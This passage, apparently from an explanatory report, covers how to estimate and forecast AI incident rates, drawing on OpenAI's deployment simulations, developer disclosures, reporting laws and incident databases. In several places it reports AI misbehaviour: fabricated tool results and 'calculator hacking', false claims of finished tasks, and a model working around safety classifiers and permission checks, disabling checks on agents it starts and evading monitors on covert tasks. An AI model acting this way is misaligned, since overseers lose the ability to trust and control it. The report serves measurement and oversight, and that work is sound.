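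The p-prime chart is also a constant-multiplier method. If the company used these eight samples to set limits for a batch of ten million, the limits would be 46 to 54 per 100,000, even though the underlying rate seems to vary by about 10 per 100,000 from week to week. The chart works much better when past and future batches are of similar size, because σ_z then reflects the variation at that size.

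### Checking the interval against later periods

A developer with a short record can start by testing the method on past periods: leaving out one period, calculating an interval from the others, and checking whether the omitted result falls inside it. Rathjens cross-validated past laboratory experiments, and some fell outside their ranges. In the invented example, each of the eight weekly results falls inside the interval calculated from the other seven.

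Forecasts of later periods are a harder test, provided that the developer fixes the interval before seeing the result. Judging a method takes more than a few results. If its intervals really had only 80% coverage, they would still contain all of the next four weekly results 41% of the time, and all of the next twelve 7% of the time, assuming the weeks are independent. Over a year of weekly forecasts, accurate 95% intervals should miss two or three times. The misses should fall on both sides and at scattered times, since a run of misses on one side suggests that the rate has changed.

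### Trends and one-off jumps

These formulas all ignore the order of the periods. If the eight invented counts had risen steadily from 33 to 70, the interval for week 9 would still be 27 to 94, centred on 50. A straight line through those rising counts predicts 73 for week 9 and reaches the upper limit of 94 around week 13. The interval would be too wide for week 9, because the formulas treat the trend as random variation, and it would soon be too low for later weeks.

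Higgins and colleagues base their method on exchangeability, which means having no reason in advance to expect one period's rate to be higher than another's. A trend or a planned model update gives such a reason. Rathjens therefore recommends accounting for drift when checking a new experiment. A developer can fit the trend and predict around it, but must then assume that the trend will continue. If the rate wanders without a clear direction, the interval is better centred on the most recent weeks than on the average of all weeks, and it should widen for forecasts further ahead.

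One-off jumps cause the opposite problem. Suppose week 9 has 150 incidents because a method for getting around the safeguards spreads online. Adding that week to the data changes the interval for week 10 from 27–94 to 15–249. Leaving it out keeps the interval narrow but assumes that nothing similar will happen again. If the company has removed the cause, it could reasonably publish the narrower interval and state that it left out week 9. Otherwise the jump is evidence about how the system behaves, and the wider interval better reflects the uncertainty about week 10.

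Old data can similarly distort the interval. Budig and colleagues warn that less relevant past studies can inflate the estimated variation and make intervals needlessly wide. A developer that drops old periods needs a reason that does not depend on the incident rates in those periods, such as a change of model. Otherwise, it could choose the history that gives the most favorable interval.

### Two or three past periods

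The same calculation gives 12 to 187 per 100,000 with only the first three invented weeks, and 0.6 to about 4,600 with only the first two. The two-week interval is so wide because the t multiplier with one degree of freedom is 12.7. The Higgins formula needs at least three periods because it uses k − 2 degrees of freedom, which would be zero with two.

*Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of such intervals in 3,024 simulated scenarios with 3 to 100 studies. With three studies, intervals from versions of the Higgins formula that used a t distribution contained the true effect of a new study nearly 100% of the time. With more studies, their coverage fell below 95%, partly because the estimate of T was often zero. A different bootstrap method had average coverage close to 95% even with three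 to five studies.

Coverage varied widely around that average from one interval to another. In one scenario with five studies and large differences between them, about 60% of the bootstrap intervals covered more than 99% of the true effects, while a few covered only 20 to 60%. Menssen's simulations also measured average coverage, so his result for five past groups does not guarantee that a particular interval computed from five reports has coverage close to 95%.

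A developer with two or three periods can still borrow T from an earlier model or a similar product. If it borrowed a T of 10.4 and used only the first two invented weeks, its 95% prediction interval would be 29 to 93 per 100,000. The interval would be that narrow almost entirely because of the borrowed value, so the developer should publish that value and its source with the interval. If it has no comparable record, it can calculate the interval from binomial variation alone and describe it as the narrowest range that could be justified.

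## How OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour rates compared with what happened

Testing the assumptions behind the earlier interval formulas requires real forecasts. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often a new ChatGPT model would misbehave and later measured the rates in real traffic. They published single-number forecasts without prediction intervals, but gave enough detail to estimate roughly how much of the error was due to chance.

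### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method, which they call deployment simulation, has four main steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Let the unreleased model write the next response.
3. Use automated graders to label each new response for every kind of misbehaviour. The share labelled as misbehaviour is the forecast.
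4. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

The graders were copies of an earlier model, GPT-5 Thinking, with fixed instructions. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as harassment or help with self-harm, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. One of them, "calculator hacking", means the model does sums with its web browser tool while acting as if it had run a search.

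The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, API use and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not hold for those uses. Only one response per conversation was graded, and all rates are per 100,000 responses.

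### When the forecasts were fixed

The main test was GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, a safety document dated 5 March 2026, included forecasts for the 11 kinds of disallowed content. For example, it forecast 46.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 responses (99.9534% compliance). It gave no intervals for these figures.

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their predictions on 6 March. They say this was before the release, but *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dates the release to 5 March. The difference hardly matters, because the measurement window ran from 12 to 26 March (days 7 to 21 after release).

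A more important change came after the release, when the team made its simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the team made the revised forecasts without knowing the results, although the model was already in use.

The revision moved eight of the 11 disallowed-content forecasts closer to the realised rate. The forecast for sexual content, for example, rose from 47 to 92 per 100,000, and the realised rate was 110. The harassment forecast moved further away, falling from 46.6 to 36.5 when the realised rate was 63.4. In ten of the 11 categories, the measured production rate was higher than the forecast in the system card, although OpenAI had expected it to be lower because other safeguards also act on the model's output.

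The team made two more corrections after seeing the outcomes. It fixed an error in a rival method's forecasts, and the fix made that method look better. It also corrected GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which had been copied as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The wrong figure had made the previous model's rates look like worse predictors than they were.

### How close the forecasts came

Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. Errors were generally within a factor of two to five, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

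The correlation is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others and any forecast that gets this broad ordering right will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The median errors are also close, at factors of 1.47 and 1.53.

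The registered test also showed no clear advantage for the simulation over the previous model's rates. It scored each forecast by the probability the forecast gave to the realised count, then averaged the scores over the 20 categories. The simulation did better in 11 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). This kind of score gives most weight to common misbehaviours. Fabricated facts, forecast at 127 and realised at 322 per 100,000, counted about 13 times as much against the simulation as harassment did. Without the fabricated facts category, the simulation would have scored better on average, so the test is weak evidence in either direction.

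OpenAI's usual alternative is a set of "challenging prompts", real conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. Williams and colleagues turned failure rates on these prompts into forecasts by fitting a line to the results of three earlier models. The simulation beat these forecasts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Before the late correction, p was 0.006. Because the correction came after the team had seen the outcomes, they say the result should not be called confirmatory.

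Simulation looks most useful for spotting large changes. In 13 cases, the rate of a disallowed-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts did so in seven. Three of the prompts' six errors were for extremism, where no model had failed on any prompt, so they predicted no change, which counted as wrong. In the ten cases where the prompts predicted a change, they got the direction right in seven.

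### Which misses chance can explain

Even if the simulation is perfect, a forecast can miss because of chance variation in the simulated and production samples. The intervals below are new calculations from the published rates, using the beta-binomial method described earlier. The production sample had about 700,000 conversations. The paper doesn't report the number of simulated responses behind the GPT-5.4 forecasts, so the table uses 200,000 as the main assumption. The study lists roughly that many GPT-5.2 conversations, and OpenAI gives one in 200,000 messages as the lowest frequency the method could be expected to measure.

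| Misbehaviour | Forecast, per 100,000 | Realised, per 100,000 | 95% prediction interval if 200,000 responses were simulated | The same for 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 0.3 to 4.3 | 0 to 5.3 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 28 to 47 | 25 to 50 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 2.4 to 9.7 | 2 to 11 |

Chance can easily explain the error in the self-harm forecast, but not the error in the calculator hacking forecast, where the interval allows at most 30 cases in the production sample and the graders found about 246. Chance also cannot explain the error for harassment unless the forecast came from fewer than about 27,000 simulated responses, which is unlikely given the sizes of the other samples. The system card's original harassment forecast of 46.6 was closer, but its interval under the main assumption was 36 to 58, which also excludes the realised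 rate.

The ratio of the realised rate to the forecast is a poor guide to whether chance caused the difference. Harassment and the mental health category (responses that reinforce delusional or manic beliefs) were both about 1.7 times as common as forecast. The mental health forecast was 3.1 per 100,000 and the realised rate was 5.2, which is inside the binomial interval because the forecast was based on so few cases.

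On the main assumption, 11 of the 20 realised rates fall inside their binomial intervals, when about 19 should. Eight of the other nine are higher than forecast, which is the more dangerous direction. Seven of the nine would still fall outside if only 100,000 responses had been simulated, so the conclusion does not depend on the exact sample size.

The error bars in the paper's charts make the misses harder to judge because they show one Bernoulli standard error, the chance scatter in a single sample. For the harassment forecast, that is about 4 per 100,000 on each side if the sample was 200,000. A 95% prediction interval extends about 9 or 10 per 100,000 on each side, and it still accounts only for chance.

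Past forecast errors give a more realistic range. The paper lists 18 retrospective forecasts of disallowed content for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and their typical error (the root mean square of the log errors) was a factor of 1.9. Multiplying the typical log error by 2.1, the t value for 18 errors, gives a 95% range from a quarter of the forecast to four times it. For GPT-5.4, 19 of the 20 realised rates fell inside that range, all except calculator hacking.

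The exact match to 95% is partly luck. The 18 errors came from only two launches and nine categories, so they are not independent. The range is also wide, from 9 to 146 per 100,000 for harassment. Still, it is a much better guide to how far to trust the forecasts than an interval of 28 to 47.

### Errors in the simulation and changes in traffic

Williams and colleagues used an extra simulation to split each GPT-5.4 forecast error into two parts. In this simulation, GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own production traffic. A faithful simulation would match the rates measured in production, so any gap beyond chance comes from the simulation itself. The original forecast used GPT-5.2's traffic, so comparing it with the extra simulation shows the effect of the change in conversations. The two errors can have opposite signs and partly cancel.

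The simulation was responsible for most of the largest errors. If it had been perfectly faithful, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, instead of the factor of 21 seen for calculator hacking. The team suspects the main cause was running the new model through different software from the production system, and says it has since fixed this. A less likely cause is that the model recognised it was being tested. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all conventional test cases.

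Some simulation errors repeat, which makes them correctable. Harassment was forecast too low at all three launches:

| Model | Forecast harassment, per 100,000 | Realised, per 100,000 | Realised ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38.6 | 70.4 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.2 | 56.0 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |

Scaling the GPT-5.4 forecast by the average of the first two ratios would have given about 68, close to the actual 63.4. The same correction would not work for self-harm, where the simulated rate was slightly too high for GPT-5.1, almost four times too low for GPT-5.2, and too high again for GPT-5.4.

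Changes in traffic were the smaller problem, but these launches were a fairly easy test of how the forecasts handle such changes, because the models belonged to one series and did similar things for similar users.

### Variation within one deployment

The median variation in rates across categories was larger under a single model than between successive models, but among the categories that varied most, changes of model made the larger difference. This comparison excluded GPT-5.4 because its data covered too short a period.

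This suggests large between-batch variation, but the data cannot isolate it from the effects of product changes. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments while each model was in use, which may explain some of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this confounding.

Small weekly samples probably also exaggerate the variation. The study has about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations from just over seven weeks, or about 27,000 a week. At 5 self-harm incidents per 100,000 conversations, a sample of that size would contain between one and two cases on average, so chance alone would move the weekly rate a lot. The team dropped weeks with unusually few conversations, but the rates for the remaining weeks still vary by chance.

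If the variation is mostly real, the accuracy of the forecasts depends on when the data was collected. The team sampled conversations from a long period to cover seasonal patterns, but now thinks the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts.

### New kinds of misbehaviour

Graders can only count misbehaviours that someone has already defined, so Williams and colleagues also used an automated audit to look for unfamiliar kinds. They predicted that no new type would occur in GPT-5.4's traffic at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 (0.003%) or more.

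The threshold comes from the size of the production sample. OpenAI assumed that the audit would detect any new type of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new types. To keep the total risk of missing one at 5%, each type could have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. A type with an expected count of 20 just meets that condition, and 20 in a sample of 700,000 is 2.86 per 100,000.

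The audit found no new type of misbehaviour. That supports the prediction only if the audit notices everything that appears ten times, and the evidence that it does is limited. In a retrospective test, the audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but this is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common. The threshold is also not especially low. In a service producing ten million responses a week, an unknown type of misbehaviour with a rate just under 2.86 per 100,000 could cause about 285 incidents a week.

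The limit is higher before release because fewer responses are available. With 200,000 simulated responses, the same rule would give a limit of 10 per 100,000. OpenAI's figure of one in 200,000 (0.5 per 100,000) is far lower because it is closer to the rate at which a single case becomes likely. A behaviour that occurs at OpenAI's rate has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 200,000 responses, but one case may not be enough for an audit to recognise a pattern.

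### Tests on public chats and coding agents

Outside researchers can replay public conversations but not OpenAI's private ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models answer messages from about 100,000 WildChat conversations, which were two to three years old. They compared the results with production rates in 19 categories.

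Of the predictions made with old public data, 95% were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the production rate, which is in effect an empirical 95% range. Using old public data reduces accuracy. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with the public WildChat dataset and 1.75 with recent production traffic.

The average combines categories with very different errors. For six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agentic work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains mostly short conversations without tools, so it gives a model few chances to misbehave in these ways. An outside auditor using WildChat should attach a much wider interval to those categories than to hate speech or violence.

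Coding agents are harder to simulate because each action depends on files and services that keep changing, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools. They used about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff working with its coding agent, Codex. When the imitating model could consult the original files and past tool results, a separate model asked to identify the real record chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without that access, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time.

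OpenAI reports that simulated misbehaviour rates for GPT-5.4 in this setting were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. The comparison used the same model and traffic on both sides, so it tests how realistic the simulation is. It doesn't show how well the method forecasts misbehaviour rates for a new agent that people use differently.

OpenAI has kept using such simulations. Its *GPT-5.5* system card estimates disallowed-content rates from representative traffic. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many high-severity warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison can inform a decision about release, but testing the forecast requires measuring the rates in actual use.

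### Forecasting from a few hundred queries

Deployment simulation needs roughly enough responses for a misbehaviour to appear. Jones and colleagues tried to forecast rarer events with the extrapolation method described earlier, which fits a line to the ten most dangerous queries in a test. They forecast three quantities for a larger set of queries: the probability that the most dangerous query produces a harmful answer, the share of queries above a chosen level of danger, and the probability of at least one harmful answer across the whole set.

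Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the result for the most dangerous query among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, and were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of a line to the extreme ones, missed by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

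The method did better at forecasting how many queries would be dangerous, with an average error of a factor of six or seven, compared with more than 2,000 for the bell curve. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer in up to 500,000 queries, based on 1,000 test queries, were off by an average factor of about 20.

Somewhat reassuringly, Jones and colleagues' forecasts for the most dangerous query were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. In OpenAI's simulation for GPT-5.4, by contrast, most of the misses beyond those expected by chance were underestimates. The two studies are not directly comparable because Jones and colleagues used artificial queries, written by a language model to extract dangerous instructions.

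Most of their tests also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. In a smaller test, they generated many answers to each query and checked them for a keyword that indicated a dangerous answer. The average error for the most dangerous query was only a factor of about 1.5, but the test covered 10,000 queries and excluded substances for which the model already gave dangerous answers at least half the time.

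Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty estimates, leaving them to future work. Even a perfect forecasting method would need them, because the most dangerous of 90,000 queries will differ by chance from one batch to another. An interval that allowed only for chance would still be too narrow if the kinds of queries changed, as they do when attackers adapt to a model's refusals.

Part of the difficulty is that measuring tiny probabilities for each query takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate them from far fewer. The method alters the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, samples answers from that version, and weights each one according to how likely the original model was to produce it. The weighted average estimates the original model's probability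 of a harmful answer. The method measures the risk of a known query, so a developer still has to find or predict the queries that users will send.

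## What developers publish now and what the law requires

Williams and colleagues could check their forecasts because they had a definition, a sample of responses and a fixed measurement window for every rate. Most other published figures come with much less information. To judge how uncertain a rate is, readers need an interval or enough data to calculate one. They also need to know what the developer counted, how many uses the count came from, which period it covers and how often the classifier is wrong.

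### OpenAI's shares of users in distress

The best-known figures of this kind are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health crisis.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, intent or ideation | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of ideation or intent) |
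| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These are not incident rates, because ChatGPT may have answered every one of these users well. OpenAI published mainly relative changes for the answers themselves, such as a 65% fall in the rate of unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm. That could be a fall from 1,000 per 100,000 to 350, or from 10 to 3.5. OpenAI also reported that 91% of the new model's answers were satisfactory in a test of more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. The sampling error on that score is about two percentage points each way, but OpenAI chose difficult conversations and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The forecasting study later reported a figure closer to an incident rate, with self-harm violations in 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses.

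The shares in the table are also hard to convert into other units. For suicide, the user and message figures have different definitions as well as different denominators. OpenAI doesn't say which week it measured, and converting a weekly share into a yearly one requires knowing how often the same people are counted again. In a stable user base, a weekly share of 0.15% would mean a yearly share of anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people showed suicidal intent every week, to 7.8%, if they were different people each week.

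Random variation is probably the smallest source of uncertainty. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users in December 2025 (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*). If OpenAI classified all of these users, binomial variation would move next week's share by only about 0.4 per 100,000 in either direction.

Classifier error could matter far more. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, but it doesn't give error rates or say whether it corrected for errors. Suppose its classifier flags 80% of the users it should. If it never flagged anyone else, a flagged share of 150 per 100,000 would imply a true share of 188 per 100,000. If it also wrongly flagged 0.1% of other users, the true share would be 63. Errors can add up across a person's messages, so a classifier that wrongly flags one message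 in 100,000 would wrongly flag about 0.1% of people who send 100 messages a week, if its errors were independent.

Because of rounding, a published rate of 0.01% of messages could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%. OpenAI also says that future measurements may not be directly comparable with these, because its definitions and methods are still changing. A second set of figures might therefore be little help in estimating how much the underlying rate varies.

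### Counts without a denominator

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for an earlier quarter and no number of users or conversations.

Such a count can be exact as a record of the past quarter and needs no interval, but comparing it with the next quarter's count is harder. If referrals were independent and nothing else changed, a quarter with 200 referrals would give a 95% prediction interval of roughly 160 to 240 for the next. A 20% rise would therefore be weak evidence of a change even under the most favourable assumptions. The real interval should be wider, because the number of users may grow and OpenAI's staff may apply the criteria differently. Rijo reports that OpenAI refers conversations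 that indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user doesn't spell out a target, means and timing. Staff must use judgment to apply this rule, so a slightly more cautious team could make many more referrals from the same conversations.

Dividing 200 referrals by the 850 million weekly users of December 2025 gives about one referral per four million users. However, the two figures cover different periods, and the rate of referrals could be far from the rate of violent plans.

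OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives a much larger count. From January to June 2026, the company made 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline, through which US companies report suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. OpenAI said in an earlier report on the same subject that it may submit several reports about one user or one piece of content, and that the total includes supplemental reports, so the number of separate incidents is smaller. Chance alone would move a count this large by about 1,000 from one half-year to the next if reports were independent, or about 3,100 if they came in clusters of ten. Both are under 3% of the total, so a large change would almost certainly not be due to chance, but it could come from better detection or more users instead of more abuse.

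OpenAI has promised a fuller account in its first Community Safety Report, which is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026, with updates every six months. Rijo notes that OpenAI promised "relevant data" but did not list the metrics. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the October announcement also left out the number of chats ended and accounts banned.

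The first period will be awkward to use as a baseline because OpenAI planned to change the safeguards partway through. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reported at the end of October that the new measures would start in the following weeks and that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence. Half-yearly totals also accumulate slowly, so matching the eight periods in the invented weekly example would take until mid-2030.

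### Anthropic's upper limit and error bars

Some developers publish an upper limit instead of an estimate. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that monitoring of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks and, more rarely, starting other agents with the checks disabled. These cases occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

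If the limit describes only the completions that Anthropic monitored, it needs no allowance for sampling. A limit on the underlying rate would need a large enough sample. By the rule of three, 30,000 completions with no cases would give 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.01%. Anthropic did find cases, so it would need more completions, about 105,000 if it found five cases. The card's summary gives neither the number of completions nor the number of cases.

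Either reading also depends on the monitor's sensitivity. If the monitor caught only one case in five, a detected rate just under 0.01% would mean a true rate of almost 0.05%. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The true rate could therefore rise from one model to the next while the detected rate stayed below 0.01%.

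The summary also mentions error bars, but for a test score. On factual questions answered without looking anything up, Mythos 5.1's net accuracy was slightly below that of the earlier Mythos 5, and the gap was within the error bars. Such error bars usually show how much a score could vary with another draw of similar questions, or with new answers to the same ones. They don't account for the difference between test questions and the questions users ask, so they are not a confidence interval for the rate of false answers in deployment.

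Developers can publish more than this. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude conversations described earlier, gave its rate with the dates, the number of conversations and a confidence interval.

### Prevalence on YouTube and Facebook

Content platforms have published rates with ranges for longer. In April 2021, YouTube introduced its violative view rate, the estimated share of views that go to videos that break its rules. YouTube calculates it by sampling views and sending the videos to human reviewers. For the last quarter of 2020, it reported a rate of 0.16 to 0.18%. Meta also samples views and has people label the content to estimate how prevalent harmful content is on Facebook. For the rarest violations, it has published only an upper limit.

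Sampling views weights each video by how often it was watched. Most chatbot responses have one reader, so the closest equivalent to a share of views is a share of responses.

The ranges describe the quarter that has just ended. Facebook's reports on hate speech show how badly they can work as forecasts:

| Quarter | Published range, per 100,000 views |
|---|---|
| July–September 2020 | 100 to 110 |
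| October–December 2020 | 70 to 80 |
| January–March 2021 | 50 to 60 |

Each new range was entirely below the one before. Each could still have been accurate for its own quarter. Facebook attributed part of the decline to changes it had made to its News Feed.

Human review avoids much of the false-positive problem, but it requires a lot of labelling when incidents are rare. If YouTube had used a simple random sample, it would have needed roughly 650,000 labelled views to get a range of 160 to 180 per 100,000. A chatbot developer with 50 incidents per 100,000 conversations would have to label about 2.2 million conversations for the same relative precision. This is a good reason to use a classifier, but readers then need the classifier's error rates to interpret the published figure.

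The table compares the figures. The Anthropic row covers only what the card's summary contains.

| Figure | Numerator | Denominator | Period | Classifier error | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, suicidal planning or intent | No count | Weekly users, number not given | One unnamed week | Discussed without error rates | None |
| OpenAI, police referrals | Over 200 | None | July–September 2026 | None | None |
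| OpenAI, CyberTipline reports | 126,597 | None | January–June 2026 | None | None |
| Anthropic, evading safeguards | No count | Monitored completions, number not given | Internal use, no dates | None | Upper limit, basis not given |
| YouTube, violative view rate | Sampled views of violating videos | All sampled views | Each quarter | Human reviewers label the sample | Range for the same quarter |

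### Single incidents, counts and rates in law

A single event triggers most AI-specific reporting duties. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers serious incidents involving systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and Article 55 covers those involving the most capable general-purpose models. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the reports go to different authorities, and nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. They add that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. Most of the 50 incidents in the running example would probably not qualify.

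California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, are narrower still and cover only a handful of developers of the most advanced models. According to Mengesha and colleagues, companies must report catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events, but need not disclose them publicly. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will produce an anonymised annual summary of the incidents, so some totals may become available.

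A regulator can count such reports, but it can't calculate a rate without knowing how much people used each system. Even a report of no incidents is hard to interpret without that figure. After ten million uses with no incidents, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03 incidents per 100,000 uses, and after ten billion the bound is a thousand times lower. Both bounds assume that the developer would have noticed every incident, which is doubtful for something like a covert loss of control.

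An incident rate would fit better under the duties to monitor systems after release. Article 72 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, and Measure 3.5 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies to the most capable models. Both require companies to collect and analyse relevant data, but Mengesha and colleagues found that neither specifies an analytical method. One developer could therefore report incidents per user and another incidents per response, using different classifiers, and a regulator would have no common basis for comparing them.

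California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, comes closer to requiring routine statistics. It covers companion chatbots, designed for ongoing social relationships with users. From July 2027, operators have to report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. They also have to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. The annual number is a count, so it would rise if more people used the chatbot, if more users were in distress, or if the operator improved safety by getting better at noticing distress.

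Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online intermediaries that use automated content moderation to publish reports with indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. This moderation error rate is different from an AI incident rate. Since early 2026, companies have had to use the European Commission's common templates for these reports. OpenAI lists reports under the Act for 2024 and 2025.

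A moderation error rate measures how often moderation decisions were wrong, but it is easily mistaken for the rate of harmful content. Suppose a platform automatically removes 1,000 posts and later finds that 50 removals were wrong. Its error rate for removals is 5%, so its precision is 95%. These numbers are not enough to calculate how many harmful posts the system missed or how common harmful posts were.

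| Law or code | What a company reports | Form |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 55 and 73 | Serious incidents | Single incidents |
| EU AI Act, Article 72; code of practice, Measure 3.5 | Monitoring after release | Data and analysis, with no set method |
| California SB 53; New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches, loss of control | Single incidents |
| California SB 243 | Referrals of users to crisis services | Yearly count |
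| EU Digital Services Act, Article 15 | Errors of automated moderation | Error rate for the moderation system |

### Why incident databases cannot supply rates

Outside researchers mostly work from public databases, which collect incidents from news stories and other disclosures. The number of incidents in such a database is roughly

E × p × q,

where E is the number of uses, p is the probability of an incident per use, and q is the share of incidents that someone reports and the database includes. Mengesha and colleagues make this separation the basis of their method. A count that doubles could mean that people used AI twice as much, that it became twice as dangerous, or that journalists paid twice as much attention.

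They tested the method on conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage them. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025 in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a database compiled from news reports. Removing duplicates and general stories left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

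The matching entries in the AI Incident Database represented two cases of harm in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one of which concerned OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's decision to publish that statistic therefore helped raise the total by a factor of thousands.

Mengesha and colleagues then used the same statistic to estimate the missing denominator. They estimated the number of US chatbot users each month, assumed that 0.15% of them had a relevant conversation each week, and arrived at about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. For the numerator, they used OpenAI's test results to estimate that the share of bad answers was about 60% until July 2025 and fell to 8% by the last quarter. This gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.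 The number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds, but the rate per relevant conversation fell from 60% to 33%.

On these estimates, the number of entries in the OECD database grew almost six times as fast as the number of harmful conversations. But the estimates are fragile. They assume a constant 0.15%, so the whole increase in the denominator comes from the growing number of users. The shares of bad answers come from tests with deliberately difficult conversations, so the totals of 2.4 and 4 million are probably much too high. The fall in the rate is more credible than its level, because a constant bias would cancel out in a comparison of the two years.

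Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 58.6% probability that exposure had grown while the harm rate had fallen, and a 9.8% probability that both had grown. They left the remaining 31.6% unclassified. These probabilities depend on rough uncertainty factors that the researchers chose themselves, two for the harm estimates and 1.5 for the exposure estimates. The probabilities describe the change between two past years and, unlike a calibrated prediction interval, have no tested coverage.

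*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 public records of failures and vulnerabilities involving AI agents. In 336 of them, an agent based on generative AI had taken the action, and 81 of these, or 24%, involved actual harm (Wilson 95% interval 20 to 29%). This percentage is a share of published records, not an incident rate, because nobody knows how many times people ran agents without anything going wrong.

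The 24% depends heavily on who publishes what. Across the whole registry, 179 of the 202 records of real attacks and spontaneous failures involved harm, compared with only five of the other 285, which are vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations. If security researchers published 100 more harmless demonstrations with generative agents, the share would fall from 24% to 19%, even though deployed agents would be no safer.

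Records from the same source also tend to be alike. When Kumar and colleagues resampled whole websites instead of single records, the interval widened to 15–38%. When they removed the ten largest sources, the share itself rose to 40%. They state that neither interval is a confidence interval for a wider population. The formula still produces two limits, but it assumes a random sample, and these records were not randomly sampled.

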